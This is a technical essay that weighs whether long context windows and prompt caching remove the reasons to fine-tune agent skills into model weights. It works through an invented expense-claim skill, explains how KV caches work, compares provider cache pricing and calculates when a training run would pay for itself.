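# Whether long contexts and prompt caching remove the pressure to fine-tune skills into weights

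## Written skills, model weights and the reasons to move a skill from one to the other

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and runs the tools the model calls until the model returns a result. Many of these tasks recur, and a reusable procedure for one kind of task is called a skill. People can keep a skill as text, often with a few scripts, for the model to read when such a task comes up. They can also train it into the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Internalization means training a model until it performs the skill without reading the text.

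One longstanding argument for internalization is that long prompts are slow and expensive. That argument looks weaker now that leading models accept about a million tokens of input and providers offer prompt caching, which reuses the computation already done on the start of a prompt. Providers also charge less for the reused part. Whether internalization is still worthwhile depends on the reason for training, and people tend to conflate several reasons.

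*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines a skill in a way that covers both text and weights. A skill is a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy (what to do at each step), T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface (the name and parameters that an agent or another program uses to call the skill). The policy may be English instructions, code, a learned controller or a mixture of these.

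### An expense form, kept as a file

Staff at an invented company claim travel costs on a PDF form. Hotels and meals go in separate fields, and foreign amounts convert at the exchange rate on the day of the receipt. Any item above €40 needs a receipt, and any claim above €1,000 needs a second approver.

The company can write this down in the format that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in October 2025 and published as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a one-line description. Longer material goes in other files that SKILL.md mentions by name. The expense skill would be structured much like Anthropic's example skill for PDFs, which keeps its form-filling instructions in forms.md and includes a Python script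 that extracts a form's fields.

When a session starts, the harness (the software around the model that builds its prompts and runs its tools) puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. An employee asks the agent to claim expenses for a trip to Lyon and attaches the receipts. The model matches the request to the description of the expense skill and issues commands to read SKILL.md and then forms.md. It runs the script, which returns the list of fields without the script or the PDF entering the prompt. Then it works out the values and fills in the form. This staged loading is called progressive disclosure.

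The file adds more tokens to process than its length suggests, because the model receives it again on every call. Tokens are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model keeps no memory of them between calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works under this constraint. After each tool call, the harness appends the result to the prompt and sends the model the whole prompt again, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request, and every earlier call and result. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

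Suppose a skill's text is s tokens long, the agent makes n calls after loading it, and each call adds t tokens of history. Over the whole task, the model takes in n·s tokens of skill text and t·n(n−1)/2 tokens of history. For a 3,000-token skill, 20 calls and 1,000 tokens per call, that is 60,000 tokens of skill text and 190,000 tokens of history. The skill total grows linearly with the number of calls, while the history total grows quadratically.

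All of it has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for the company's most capable model. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500 pages, of which the expense skill would take up 0.3 per cent. When a conversation exceeds a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and details of a skill loaded early on may well be lost.

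### The same form in the weights

To internalize the skill, the company would fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples the company chooses. It could collect past requests and receipts with the correctly completed forms, or record what a capable model does with the skill file in its context. For each example, the training program computes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities. It repeats this over the whole set. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it told developers that a few dozen examples could give strong results, and it charged $25 per million training tokens.

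Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and leaves the company with a second copy of the model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is much smaller. The original weights stay frozen, and for a d × d weight matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d). The layer then computes (W + BA)x instead of Wx. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. The adapter is a separate file, which an operator can attach to the model for expense claims and detach afterwards.

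At run time the employee makes the same request. The prompt contains the request, the receipts and the tool descriptions, and there is no SKILL.md to read. The model starts filling in the fields immediately. If training went well, it puts the hotel in the hotel field and converts the currency at the right day's rate. The loop runs as before and the history still accumulates, but without the 60,000 tokens of skill text or the calls that fetched it.

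Even a company that trains a skill into the weights will probably keep the skill's script, because it has little reason to make the model do the script's work. Anthropic points out that sorting a list by generating tokens costs far more than running a sorting program, and that code gives the same result each time. Training mostly replaces the written instructions. It can also remove the interface, R, which Jiang and colleagues count as part of a skill. Without R, they write, what remains is internal knowledge that no program can call. An adapter keeps something like this interface, since an operator can attach it on purpose, but a rule merged into the main weights does not.

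### Six reasons to train

Several of the reasons to move a skill into weights are older than agents. In a 2023 talk summarized by AI Engineer, a conference for developers, Hennings argued that a lighter model could, after training, match a prompted one at higher speed and lower cost, and that dropping the repeated instructions would leave more room in the context window. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training skills into weights, adds that retrieval can bring in misleading text and that a model working from a prompt never acquires the skill. Together, these arguments contain six separate pressures to fine-tune, and we should expect different evidence for each if long contexts and caching had removed it.

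Token cost is the plainest reason to move a skill into weights. The company pays for the skill's text at every call, and Lu and colleagues object that this overhead compounds over a long interaction. Caching lowers the price of those tokens but not their number. If the lower price is enough to remove the pressure to fine-tune, a claim should cost only a few per cent more to process with the skill file in context than without it, and the company would have to process an implausible number of claims to recover the cost of a training run.

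Waiting time comes from prefill, the computation a model does over its input before it writes anything. Prompt caching lets the model skip the part of the input it has already processed. If this removes the pressure to fine-tune, the first word of the answer should arrive about as quickly with the skill in the prompt as without it. Caching does not remove the extra calls that open the skill's files, but fine-tuning the skill into the weights does.

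Prompt caching doesn't free room in the context window, because Anthropic counts cached tokens toward the limit. Whether skills fit depends on the size of the window and on loading them only when needed. One 3,000-token expense skill takes up little of a million-token window, but 300 skills of that length, all loaded at once, would take up 900,000 tokens. If limited room is no longer a reason to move skills into weights, agents with large skill libraries should finish long tasks without compacting their context more often than agents with no skills installed.

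Another reason to train a skill into weights is that a model may fail to find or follow the written version. A model that misreads the one-line description never opens the expense file, and a model that opens it can still forget the second approver. A longer window may not help with either failure, and it may make them worse by letting in more irrelevant material. If this pressure had gone, a model with the file would complete claims as reliably as one trained on them, and its success rate would not fall as the history and the number of installed skills grew.

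One reason to fine-tune a skill is the hope that a model trained on many cases will generalize better than one given a page of rules. Eventually an expense claim will arrive that the rules don't cover, such as a hotel bill that includes breakfast in the room rate. Prompt caching doesn't change how the model handles such a claim, because it only reuses computation the model would otherwise repeat. A long context might help, because it has room for a hundred worked claims alongside the rules. If it does, a model with the rules and worked claims in its context should handle the hotel bill at least as well as a model trained on the same material.

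The last reason to move a skill into weights is to use a cheaper model. Posit (2026), a data-science software company, gives the usual argument in its newsletter: a frontier model does some regular task reliably but is expensive, cheaper models aren't quite reliable enough, and a small open model with fine-tuning might be both reliable and cheap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, against $1 and $5 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Cache discounts apply only to input, so the large model's output still costs ten times as much. The pressure to fine-tune could therefore remain even if skill text were free. For long contexts to remove it, the small model would have to do as well with the skill file in its context as it does after training.

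### What the company gives up with the text

A written skill is legible, meaning that people can read, edit and delete it. A finance officer can open the expense skill to see how the agent treats receipts. If the receipt threshold moves from €40 to €50, she changes one number, and if the company drops the expense form, she deletes the folder. A fine-tuned model has no line of text stating the €40 rule, so she has to test the model on sample claims to find out what it does, and somebody has to train it again to change the rule. She can remove a skill stored in an adapter by detaching the adapter, but if the training changed the main weights, she has to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

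Being able to read a skill matters most when it comes from somebody else. Anthropic advises users to read the bundled files before installing a skill from a less trusted source and to watch for instructions that connect the model to untrusted outside addresses. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a large agent marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Those skills were easy to write and share because they were text, but this also meant a reviewer could inspect them. If an adapter had been trained to do the same harm, a reviewer could not have detected it by reading the weights.

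A skill file shows what the company told the model, but the model can ignore those instructions. Its general habits, which no skill file describes, also affect what it does with the form. Still, a reviewer who finds a wrong result can compare it with the written instruction, which isn't possible when the skill exists only in the weights.

Few companies will pay much more, or accept much worse results, to keep a skill in readable text. If a fine-tuned model handled claims at a fifth of the cost, or got noticeably more of them right, most would use it even though nobody could read the skill any longer.

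### Is reading enough?

OpenAI now favors text over fine-tuning, at least for its customers. In 2025 it still recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing a fine-tuned model to a tailored suit. In May 2026 it began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. Under its schedule, organizations that had never used the platform lost access on May 7, those with no recent use lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers can start no new training jobs from January 6, 2027. GPT-6 Astra supports skills but not fine-tuning. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the company's email to developers, in which OpenAI said that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Sawers writes for Tessl, which has an interest in the story because it sells tooling for skills, but the quoted explanation comes from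 OpenAI.

A more ambitious version of the view is that long contexts could replace learning on the job. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth of context lengths at 30 times per year. It describes very long contexts as one way for models to keep acquiring knowledge, but says current windows are too short for much of that. I would not rely on the growth rate, because in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window is 1 million tokens for every model from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2.

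OpenAI's withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies with the most resources have not stopped training. Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, as saying that a small group of firms such as Cursor and Cognition train more than ever while everyone else works on the harness. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), a blog post on the same news, notes that the big laboratories train their own harness designs into their models. They do this while steering customers toward text.

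Lu and colleagues take the opposite view on principle. They write that a model following a skill description in its prompt is "executing skills, not learning them", because the competence is in the context rather than the model. They compare it to a person who never gets past following explicit instructions, and they consider this lack of learning a more serious problem than token overhead or bad retrieval. Caching and longer context windows would not address it.

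If a model with the expense file fills in every form as well as a trained model would, including those with odd hotel bills, then the objection that it has not learned the skill only describes where the skill is stored and makes no practical difference to the company. A defender of text would say that storing the skill outside the model is the whole attraction, because the finance officer can then delete it. The objection has practical force if the trained model does better on expense claims that neither the file nor the examples cover.

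The two sides are also discussing very different models. OpenAI's email is about GPT-5.5 and similar models, whereas Lu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A frontier model may follow the expense file so well that training adds nothing, while a small model given the same file may get the fields wrong until it is trained. Both sides could then be right about the models they discuss, and the case for training would depend on how much a company saves by using the small one.

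## How prompt caching works and how much waiting it saves

The time prompt caching saves depends on how much of the wait is spent reading the prompt, which varies a lot with the prompt's length.

### From the prompt to the first word

Suppose the expense agent sends a prompt that contains the skill file and a claim for a €62 dinner. The server splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, of which a large model has several dozen. In every layer, the model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. In OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, a guide for developers, the query represents what the token needs from its context, the key what the token stands for, and the value the information it can contribute. For token i, the layer compares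 its query with the keys of all tokens up to i and mixes their values:

output_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} w_ij v_j, with w_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel. The skill text affects the answer through these comparisons. In a simplified picture, the query of the token "62" matches the key of "€40" in the receipt rule, and the matching value carries the rule into the vector for the dinner.

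During prefill, the model does this for every input token. It then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the server uses these probabilities to pick the first output token. Engineers call the wait for this token the time to first token. After that, the model generates one token at a time. Computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the server stores them in what is called the KV cache. It can discard the queries because no later token uses them.

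### What a second call reuses

With prompt caching, the server keeps the keys and values for the next call instead of discarding them when the current call ends. They can be reused because the sum above runs only over earlier tokens, so later text cannot change a token's keys and values. If a second prompt opens with the same 100,000 tokens as the first, the server can load their keys and values, and the model has to process only what follows.

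When 1,000 new tokens follow a cached prompt of 100,000 tokens, the model computes a query, key and value for each new token in every layer. It compares each query with the cached keys and with the keys of the new tokens before it. This takes about 100 million comparisons per attention head in each layer, while processing all 101,000 tokens from scratch would take about 5.1 billion, so the cache removes 98 per cent of the comparisons.

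The new tokens still attend to every word of the skill, so caching doesn't affect how well the model follows it. According to *Prompt caching*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, the response is the same with or without the cache. A model that tends to leave out the second approver will do so just as often when the skill is cached.

If the finance officer instead changes €40 to €50 near the start of the prompt, the stored keys and values of every later token still have the old figure mixed into them, even where the later text is unchanged. The server can therefore reuse only an exact prefix, meaning the tokens before the first difference. *TripleKV* (2026) describes how popular serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang cut the stored keys and values into blocks of fixed size and label each block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents and everything before it. A new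 request matches blocks from the beginning until one differs. *EfficientAgent* (2026) points out that an agent harness that rewrites early history loses the cache for all the later text. If the harness only appends, it keeps nearly all of the cache.

Commercial providers limit which prefixes they cache. Anthropic requires at least 512 tokens on its newest models and 4,096 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while OpenAI requires at least 1,024 on GPT-5.6 and later models. These minimums apply to the whole prefix, so the server can cache even a 200-token skill if it comes after a long enough conversation. Both companies save prefixes only at breakpoints, which are positions that the developer marks or the provider places automatically. A later request benefits only if the server checks for a saved prefix at one of those positions.

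### Why caches expire, and where they are

Keys and values take up far more room than text. For each token, a server stores 2·L·H·d·s bytes, where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads with their own keys and values, d the length of a key and s the bytes per number. With 60 layers, 8 heads, keys of length 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes about 246 kilobytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 25 gigabytes. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), a study of coding agents that included two in production at a large cloud provider, reported reusable prefixes of 3 to 134 gigabytes for the model GLM-4.7. It also found that the waits between an agent's calls were very irregular, which makes it hard for a server to choose which caches to keep.

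Providers therefore delete caches after a set time. Anthropic keeps an entry for 5 minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and every reuse restarts the clock at no extra charge. The clock starts when a request begins, so if the model takes 4 minutes to write an answer, the next request has to start within about a minute. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenAI guarantees 30 minutes and offers 12 hours at a higher price. For older models, it keeps entries for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity or for up to a day, depending on the setting. If the employee goes to lunch while the agent waits for a missing receipt, a 5-minute cache will have expired by the time she returns.

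A request also has to reach a machine that holds the cache. On models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose the machine from a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens, combined with an optional key from the developer. One coding customer raised the share of input it read from cache from 60 to 87 per cent by supplying the key. Above about 15 requests a minute for one combination of prefix and key, OpenAI sends the excess to other machines, each of which misses once before it has the prefix cached. At the end of the month, 60 expense requests a minute would spread over about four machines, so the company would wait for about four uncached reads of the skill. Routing is automatic on the newer models, but OpenAI still says traffic may overflow above 15 requests a minute.

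### How much sooner the first token arrives

OpenAI ran a series of prompts 2,300 times and compared cached with uncached requests. With the cache, the first token arrived 7 per cent sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67 per cent sooner for prompts above 150,000 tokens. OpenAI doesn't name the model or give the waiting times in seconds.

The small saving on short prompts suggests that most of the wait comes from things caching doesn't affect, such as the network and the queue at the server, rather than from reading the 1,024 tokens. If prefill took the same time per token at every length, a saving of 7 per cent at 1,024 tokens would grow to about 92 per cent at 150,000. The measured saving was much lower, so either prefill takes less time per token on long prompts or loading a large cache takes time.

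OpenAI has not updated these figures in its current guide, which lists a price discount of up to 95 per cent but gives no number for the gain in speed. OpenAI also warns that a request billed at the cached rate may not reuse stored keys and values or respond any faster.

An independent test on agents found smaller gains than OpenAI's best case. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) had agents answer research questions by searching the web, using a 10,000-token system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start). They ran 40 sessions for each model and caching strategy. With the best strategy for each model, the first token arrived 6 per cent sooner on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 per cent on GPT-5.2, 23 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 per cent on GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact figures probably no longer hold.

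Caching everything was sometimes worse than caching only the system prompt. On GPT-4o, the first token arrived 9 per cent later with everything cached than with no caching, but 31 per cent sooner with only the system prompt cached. Lumer and colleagues think the likely cause is the overhead of storing search results that are of little further use. The effect depends on the provider, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's first token arrived 21 to 23 per cent sooner under every strategy.

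On a busy server, reuse can also shorten the wait by leaving more computing time for other requests. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) compared the cache manager CacheScout with standard vLLM on four multi-agent workloads. CacheScout raised the share of prompts served from cache by 10 to 18 percentage points and cut the mean time to first token by 18 to 45 per cent. These gains come from better cache management and add to what vLLM's own caching already saves.

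### What breaks a cache

OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* and Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* list many of the same causes of cache misses. The first documents a tool for finding out why a request missed the cache.

| Change | What the model has to process again | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An edit early in the prompt, such as a new timestamp | Everything after the edit | Put changing text at the end |
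| A tool added, removed or reordered | Usually the whole prompt, because tool definitions come near the start | Keep the list fixed and restrict which tools the model may call |
| A switch to another model | The whole prompt | Choose the model at the start of the session |
| A different reasoning effort | On most Claude models, the whole prompt | On some newer models, append the change as a message |
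| Compaction | The summary that replaces the conversation | Compact between tasks |
| A pause longer than the cache's lifetime | The whole prompt | Pay for a longer lifetime |

Some of these happen without anyone intending them. If Claude Code has loaded an outside server's tools into the start of the prompt and that server's process crashes, the tool list changes and the next request is slow. By default, Claude Code avoids this on supported models by leaving such tools out of the start of the prompt and appending them when the model needs them.

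Compaction takes time because the model has to read the whole conversation, write a summary, and then process the summary as new text. In Claude Code, the summary request begins with the same text as the conversation, so while the cache is alive the model reads the history quickly and spends most of the time writing. After the cache expires, the model has to read the full history again, which is why Anthropic says compaction costs most when a user returns to an old session. The next turn is fast in both cases because the summary is short. The system prompt usually stays in the cache, but a skill the agent loaded during the conversation does not, and if the agent opens the file again the model has to read it as new text.

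### Skills, other models and adapters

A written skill works well with prompt caching as long as the harness adds it at the end. When someone invokes a skill in Claude Code, the harness inserts the instructions as a new message after the existing conversation. Nothing earlier changes, so the model reads the history from the cache and processes only the skill. On the next call, the skill is part of the prefix too. Installing a package of skills mid-session also keeps the cache, for the same reason.

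A Claude Code skill can also specify which model runs it, so a company might have a cheap model process expense claims. If that model isn't the one already in use, it can't use the existing cache, because its different weights would produce different keys and values from the same text. It has to process the entire conversation from scratch. The session returns to its usual model at the user's next prompt.

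A skill trained into a LoRA adapter has the same problem. Attaching the adapter changes the outputs of the layers it modifies, so the base model's keys and values no longer match those the adapted model would compute. An operator who attaches the expense adapter halfway through a long conversation must have the model reread the history or accept the mismatch. Rereading means processing the whole conversation again, while the written skill would have added only 3,000 tokens. Training avoids this only if the same fine-tuned model handles the session from the beginning.

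### Missed caches on GPT-5.6

In July 2026, developers began to report that caching had stopped working for them on GPT-5.6. The most detailed report, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes* (2026), included a controlled test. A developer sent a fixed text of about 3,900 tokens followed by a short question. When the developer repeated the whole prompt 3 seconds later, the model read all of it from the cache. When only the question changed, the model read nothing from the cache and stored the full prompt again. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini reused the fixed text.

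The developer later reported that, according to OpenAI's support team, the behavior was intended. GPT-5.6 no longer matches prefixes in steps of 128 tokens. It saves one prefix, which ends at the latest message, so a prompt with a different last message doesn't match. The developer then marked a breakpoint at the end of the fixed text, and the model reused all 4,199 of its tokens with every new question.

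This account is secondhand, but OpenAI now describes the same problem in its guide, says it is especially common among customers moving to GPT-5.6 or later, and recommends the same fix. In another complaint, *Prompt Caching Is a Core GPT-5.6 Feature*, a developer using Microsoft's Azure cloud measured a 96 per cent cache hit rate through one programming interface and zero through another. The reply only asked for more details, so the cause is still unknown.

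An agent that keeps appending to one conversation should rarely meet this problem, because GPT-5.6 also checks the endings of up to 20 earlier messages. The problem affects a company that puts the expense skill at the top of a prompt and sends each claim as a separate call. Without a marked breakpoint, the model would process the skill from scratch for every claim, and fine-tuning would seem to save more time than it would compared with a properly cached prompt.

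### The waiting that fine-tuning would still remove

Even with a well-managed cache, the model has to read the skill once. In OpenAI's test, reading 1,024 tokens took about 7 per cent of the wait. At that rate, a 3,000-token skill would add roughly a fifth to the wait for a short prompt, and only on the call that loads it. A developer can hide this delay by prewarming, which means sending the opening of the prompt in advance so that the cache is ready when the user arrives. Prewarming works for a skill at the start of the prompt, but not for one that the agent opens after the employee has sent her receipts, because the text before that skill is different every time.

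After a long pause, fine-tuning would remove only part of the wait, because the model would still have to reread the agent's history. If the cache expires when the agent has accumulated 20,000 tokens of history and 3,000 tokens of skill text, the model must reread all 23,000 tokens, and a fine-tuned model would still have to reread 20,000 of them.

Opening the skill files probably takes more time than reading them. Opening SKILL.md and then forms.md takes two extra calls, each with its own wait for a first token. In OpenAI's test, caching cut that wait by only 7 per cent on the shortest prompts and by 67 per cent on the longest. Two extra calls add a tenth to a task of 20 calls, but they would triple the number of calls for an expense claim that a trained model could complete in one. Putting the skill in the fixed part of the prompt avoids the extra calls, but the skill is then in the prompt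 for every task, including those unrelated to expenses.

The last delay comes while the model writes its output. Each output token attends to every key in the context, including the skill's, so a longer context means more work per token whether or not the keys were cached. In a context of 23,000 tokens, the skill accounts for 13 per cent of the keys, and attention is only part of the work in each layer, so the slowdown from one skill should be less than 13 per cent. OpenAI's test and the one by Lumer and colleagues timed only the first token, so neither measured this slowdown.

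## What a cached skill costs, and when training would be cheaper

Providers charge for every token a model reads or writes, and an agent reads its skill again on every call. With caching, the skill's text costs slightly more than normal on the first call and a small fraction of the normal price on each later call.

### Prices in November 2026

Providers now charge separately for storing a prompt and reusing it. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, a cache write, which stores part of a prompt, costs 1.25 times the normal input price if the cache lasts 5 minutes and 2 times if it lasts an hour. A cache read, which reuses the stored part, costs 10 per cent of the normal input price on most models, 5 per cent on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 2.5 per cent on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. These rates replace the normal input charge.

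OpenAI used to store prompts for free, and its older caching guide still lists no additional fees. From GPT-5.6 on, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for a cache write that lasts at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for one that lasts at least 12 hours. Google Cloud charges 1.25 times the input price for writes on three of its Gemini 4 models. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, using the cheapest write option.

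| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read | Read as share of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 15.00 | 3.75 | 0.15 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 5% |
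| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 | 1.875 | 0.075 | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, short prompts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 10% |

The Chinese developer DeepSeek charges even less for cached reads. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens outside peak hours and $0.003 per million cached tokens, or 2 per cent of the uncached price. Prices double at peak times, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the same doubling for cached input on the larger V4 Pro. Google also charges for cache storage on one of its Flash models, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour, rising to $1.00 in January 2027. At the $0.50 rate, keeping a 5,000-token skill in that cache for a month costs $1.80 whether or not anyone uses it.

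OpenAI's discount on cached input has grown with almost every model generation. *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024) introduced it at 50 per cent for GPT-4o. It rose to 75 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 90 per cent on the GPT-5 models, which OpenAI attributed to a more efficient inference stack, and it is 95 per cent on GPT-6.2. The new charge for cache writes offsets part of this saving. Relative to the input price, a free write with reads at 10 per cent is cheaper for conversations of up to five calls, the two schemes cost the same at six, and today's terms are cheaper for longer conversations, including those of agents that make dozens of calls.

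Long prompts used to raise the price per token as well. Anthropic now charges the same rate up to a million tokens on all its recent models except Haiku 5.5, whose prices are five times as high once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. The higher rate applies to the whole request, including the cached part. OpenAI similarly doubled GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates above 272,000 tokens, but its November price list shows no separate long-context price for GPT-6.2.

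### One skill over fifty calls

Suppose the company's expense skill has grown to 5,000 tokens, and a claim with two weeks of receipts takes 50 calls. Let S be the length of the skill, p the input price per token, w the write multiplier, r the read multiplier and n the number of calls with the skill in context. The first of these calls writes the skill to the cache and the other n − 1 read it, so the skill costs

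C = S·p·(w + r(n − 1))

On Opus 5.5, reading the skill once without caching costs 5,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $0.02, so fifty readings cost $1.00. With a 5-minute cache that never expires between readings, the fifty cost $0.02 × (1.25 + 0.05 × 49) = $0.074, about 93 per cent less.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million tokens for cached reads. The skill costs $2.50 uncached. Cached, with one write and 49 reads, it costs $0.05 × (1.25 + 0.025 × 49) = $0.124, half of which is the write. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported on November 9 that Anthropic had cut the price of its top model by a fifth, so the same cached skill costs $0.099 on Fable 5.2. Cached reads now cost the same per token on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, even though Fable 5.2's input price is twice as high.

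Whether $0.074 matters depends on what the rest of the session costs. Say the agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each call adds 1,000 tokens of history, 400 of them written by the model. On Opus 5.5:

- output comes to 20,000 tokens, or $0.40;
- cache writes come to 59,000 tokens, or $0.30;
- cache reads come to about 1.67 million tokens, or $0.33.

The Opus session costs $1.03 without the skill, and the skill adds 7 per cent. On Fable 5.2 it adds 6 per cent. Without caching, the Opus session would cost $7.30 and the skill would add 14 per cent. Caching therefore makes the skill a smaller part of the bill, but it saves more money on the history, which is far longer.

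Opening the skill's files adds less than a cent in total if it takes two extra calls early in the session, each reading 10,000 cached tokens and writing a 100-token command.

### When the cache expires

The formula assumes that every call after the first reads the skill from the cache. If the employee answers the agent's questions so slowly that a 5-minute cache expires before every call, the company pays for 50 writes. On Opus 5.5 that is $1.25, a quarter more than it would pay with caching switched off. An hour-long cache would cost $0.02 × (2 + 0.05 × 49) = $0.089. The longer lifetime adds only $0.015 to a session without pauses, so it is worth paying for if the agent often waits for people.

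Most sessions will be somewhere in between. If m of the n calls write the skill to the cache, the cost is S·p·(w·m + r(n − m)), and each additional miss on Opus 5.5 adds $0.024, about a third of what the skill costs over the whole session. Raising the hit rate from 60 to 87 per cent, as the coding customer did, would cut the cost of a 5,000-token skill on Opus 5.5 over 50 calls from $0.53 to $0.21.

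Those figures probably overstate the cost, because hit rates cover all input tokens, including new ones that could not have been cached. OpenAI describes two example deployments, a judge that grades one conversation per call, with a hit rate of about 70 per cent, and a multi-turn agent, with a hit rate above 90 per cent. The judge may well read its fixed instructions from the cache every time, and its hit rate would still be below 100 per cent because each call includes a new conversation to grade.

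When the cache expires, caching the agent's history again costs much more than caching the skill text again. By the fortieth call, the prompt holds 49,000 tokens besides the skill, and writing them to the cache again costs about $0.25, compared with $0.025 for the skill. Training would save only the $0.025, so a company with frequent cache misses would save more by fixing its cache.

Price steps and minimum lengths make some skills cost more than the formula gives. On Haiku 5.5, a 5,000-token skill makes the prompt pass the 100,000-token threshold about five calls sooner. Each of those calls costs around half a cent more, and the extra charges add up to several times the cost of the skill text itself.

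A skill can also be too short to cache. If the company sends each claim as a separate call with only a short skill in front of it, the shared text may fall below OpenAI's minimum of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI calculates that over ten requests, at a read rate of 10 per cent, padding a shared prefix of 221 tokens or more to 1,024 tokens is cheaper than sending it uncached. The padding can be useful text, such as a few worked claims.

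### How many sessions repay a training run

Suppose a provider would fine-tune Opus 5.5 on the expense skill and serve the trained model at the ordinary price. If training costs T and the skill's text costs C per session, the company recovers the training cost after T / C sessions. With T = $1,000 and C = $0.074, that is about 13,500 sessions, compared with 1,000 without caching. A company that handles 500 long claims a month would recover the cost in two years and three months with caching, or two months without it.

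The next table varies training cost, session length and hit rate (the share of calls that read the skill from the cache), all at Opus 5.5 prices.

| Session | Skill cost per session | Sessions to recover $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls, one write | $0.034 | 2,900 | 29,400 | 294,000 |
| 50 calls, one write | $0.074 | 1,350 | 13,500 | 135,000 |
| 200 calls, one write | $0.224 | 450 | 4,500 | 44,600 |
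| 50 calls, 87% hit rate | $0.206 | 490 | 4,900 | 48,500 |
| 50 calls, 60% hit rate | $0.53 | 190 | 1,900 | 18,900 |
| 50 calls, no caching | $1.00 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The case for training is weakest for tasks that take a single call. If claims arrive often enough to keep the skill in the cache, the skill costs a tenth of a cent per claim, and recovering $1,000 takes a million claims. If they arrive so rarely that the cache is always cold, the skill costs 2 cents per claim, and recovery takes 50,000 claims, but those arrive slowly by assumption.

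OpenAI's prices for its remaining fine-tuning customers suggest that $1,000 is a realistic price for training. Training GPT-4.1 costs $25 per million tokens. Two hundred recorded sessions of 60,000 tokens each, used three times in training, come to 36 million tokens, or $900. Recording those sessions with Opus 5.5 and the skill file would cost another $220. OpenAI charged $100 an hour to train its reasoning model o4-mini, so $1,000 bought ten hours.

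Labor could easily cost more than either. Someone has to check that the recorded claims are correct, and at ten minutes each, 200 claims take 33 hours. A fair comparison would subtract the time spent writing and testing the skill file, but the company has to do most of that work anyway if it uses the file to record the sessions. So $1,000 is low for anything beyond a quick experiment, and the $10,000 column may be more accurate for an important skill.

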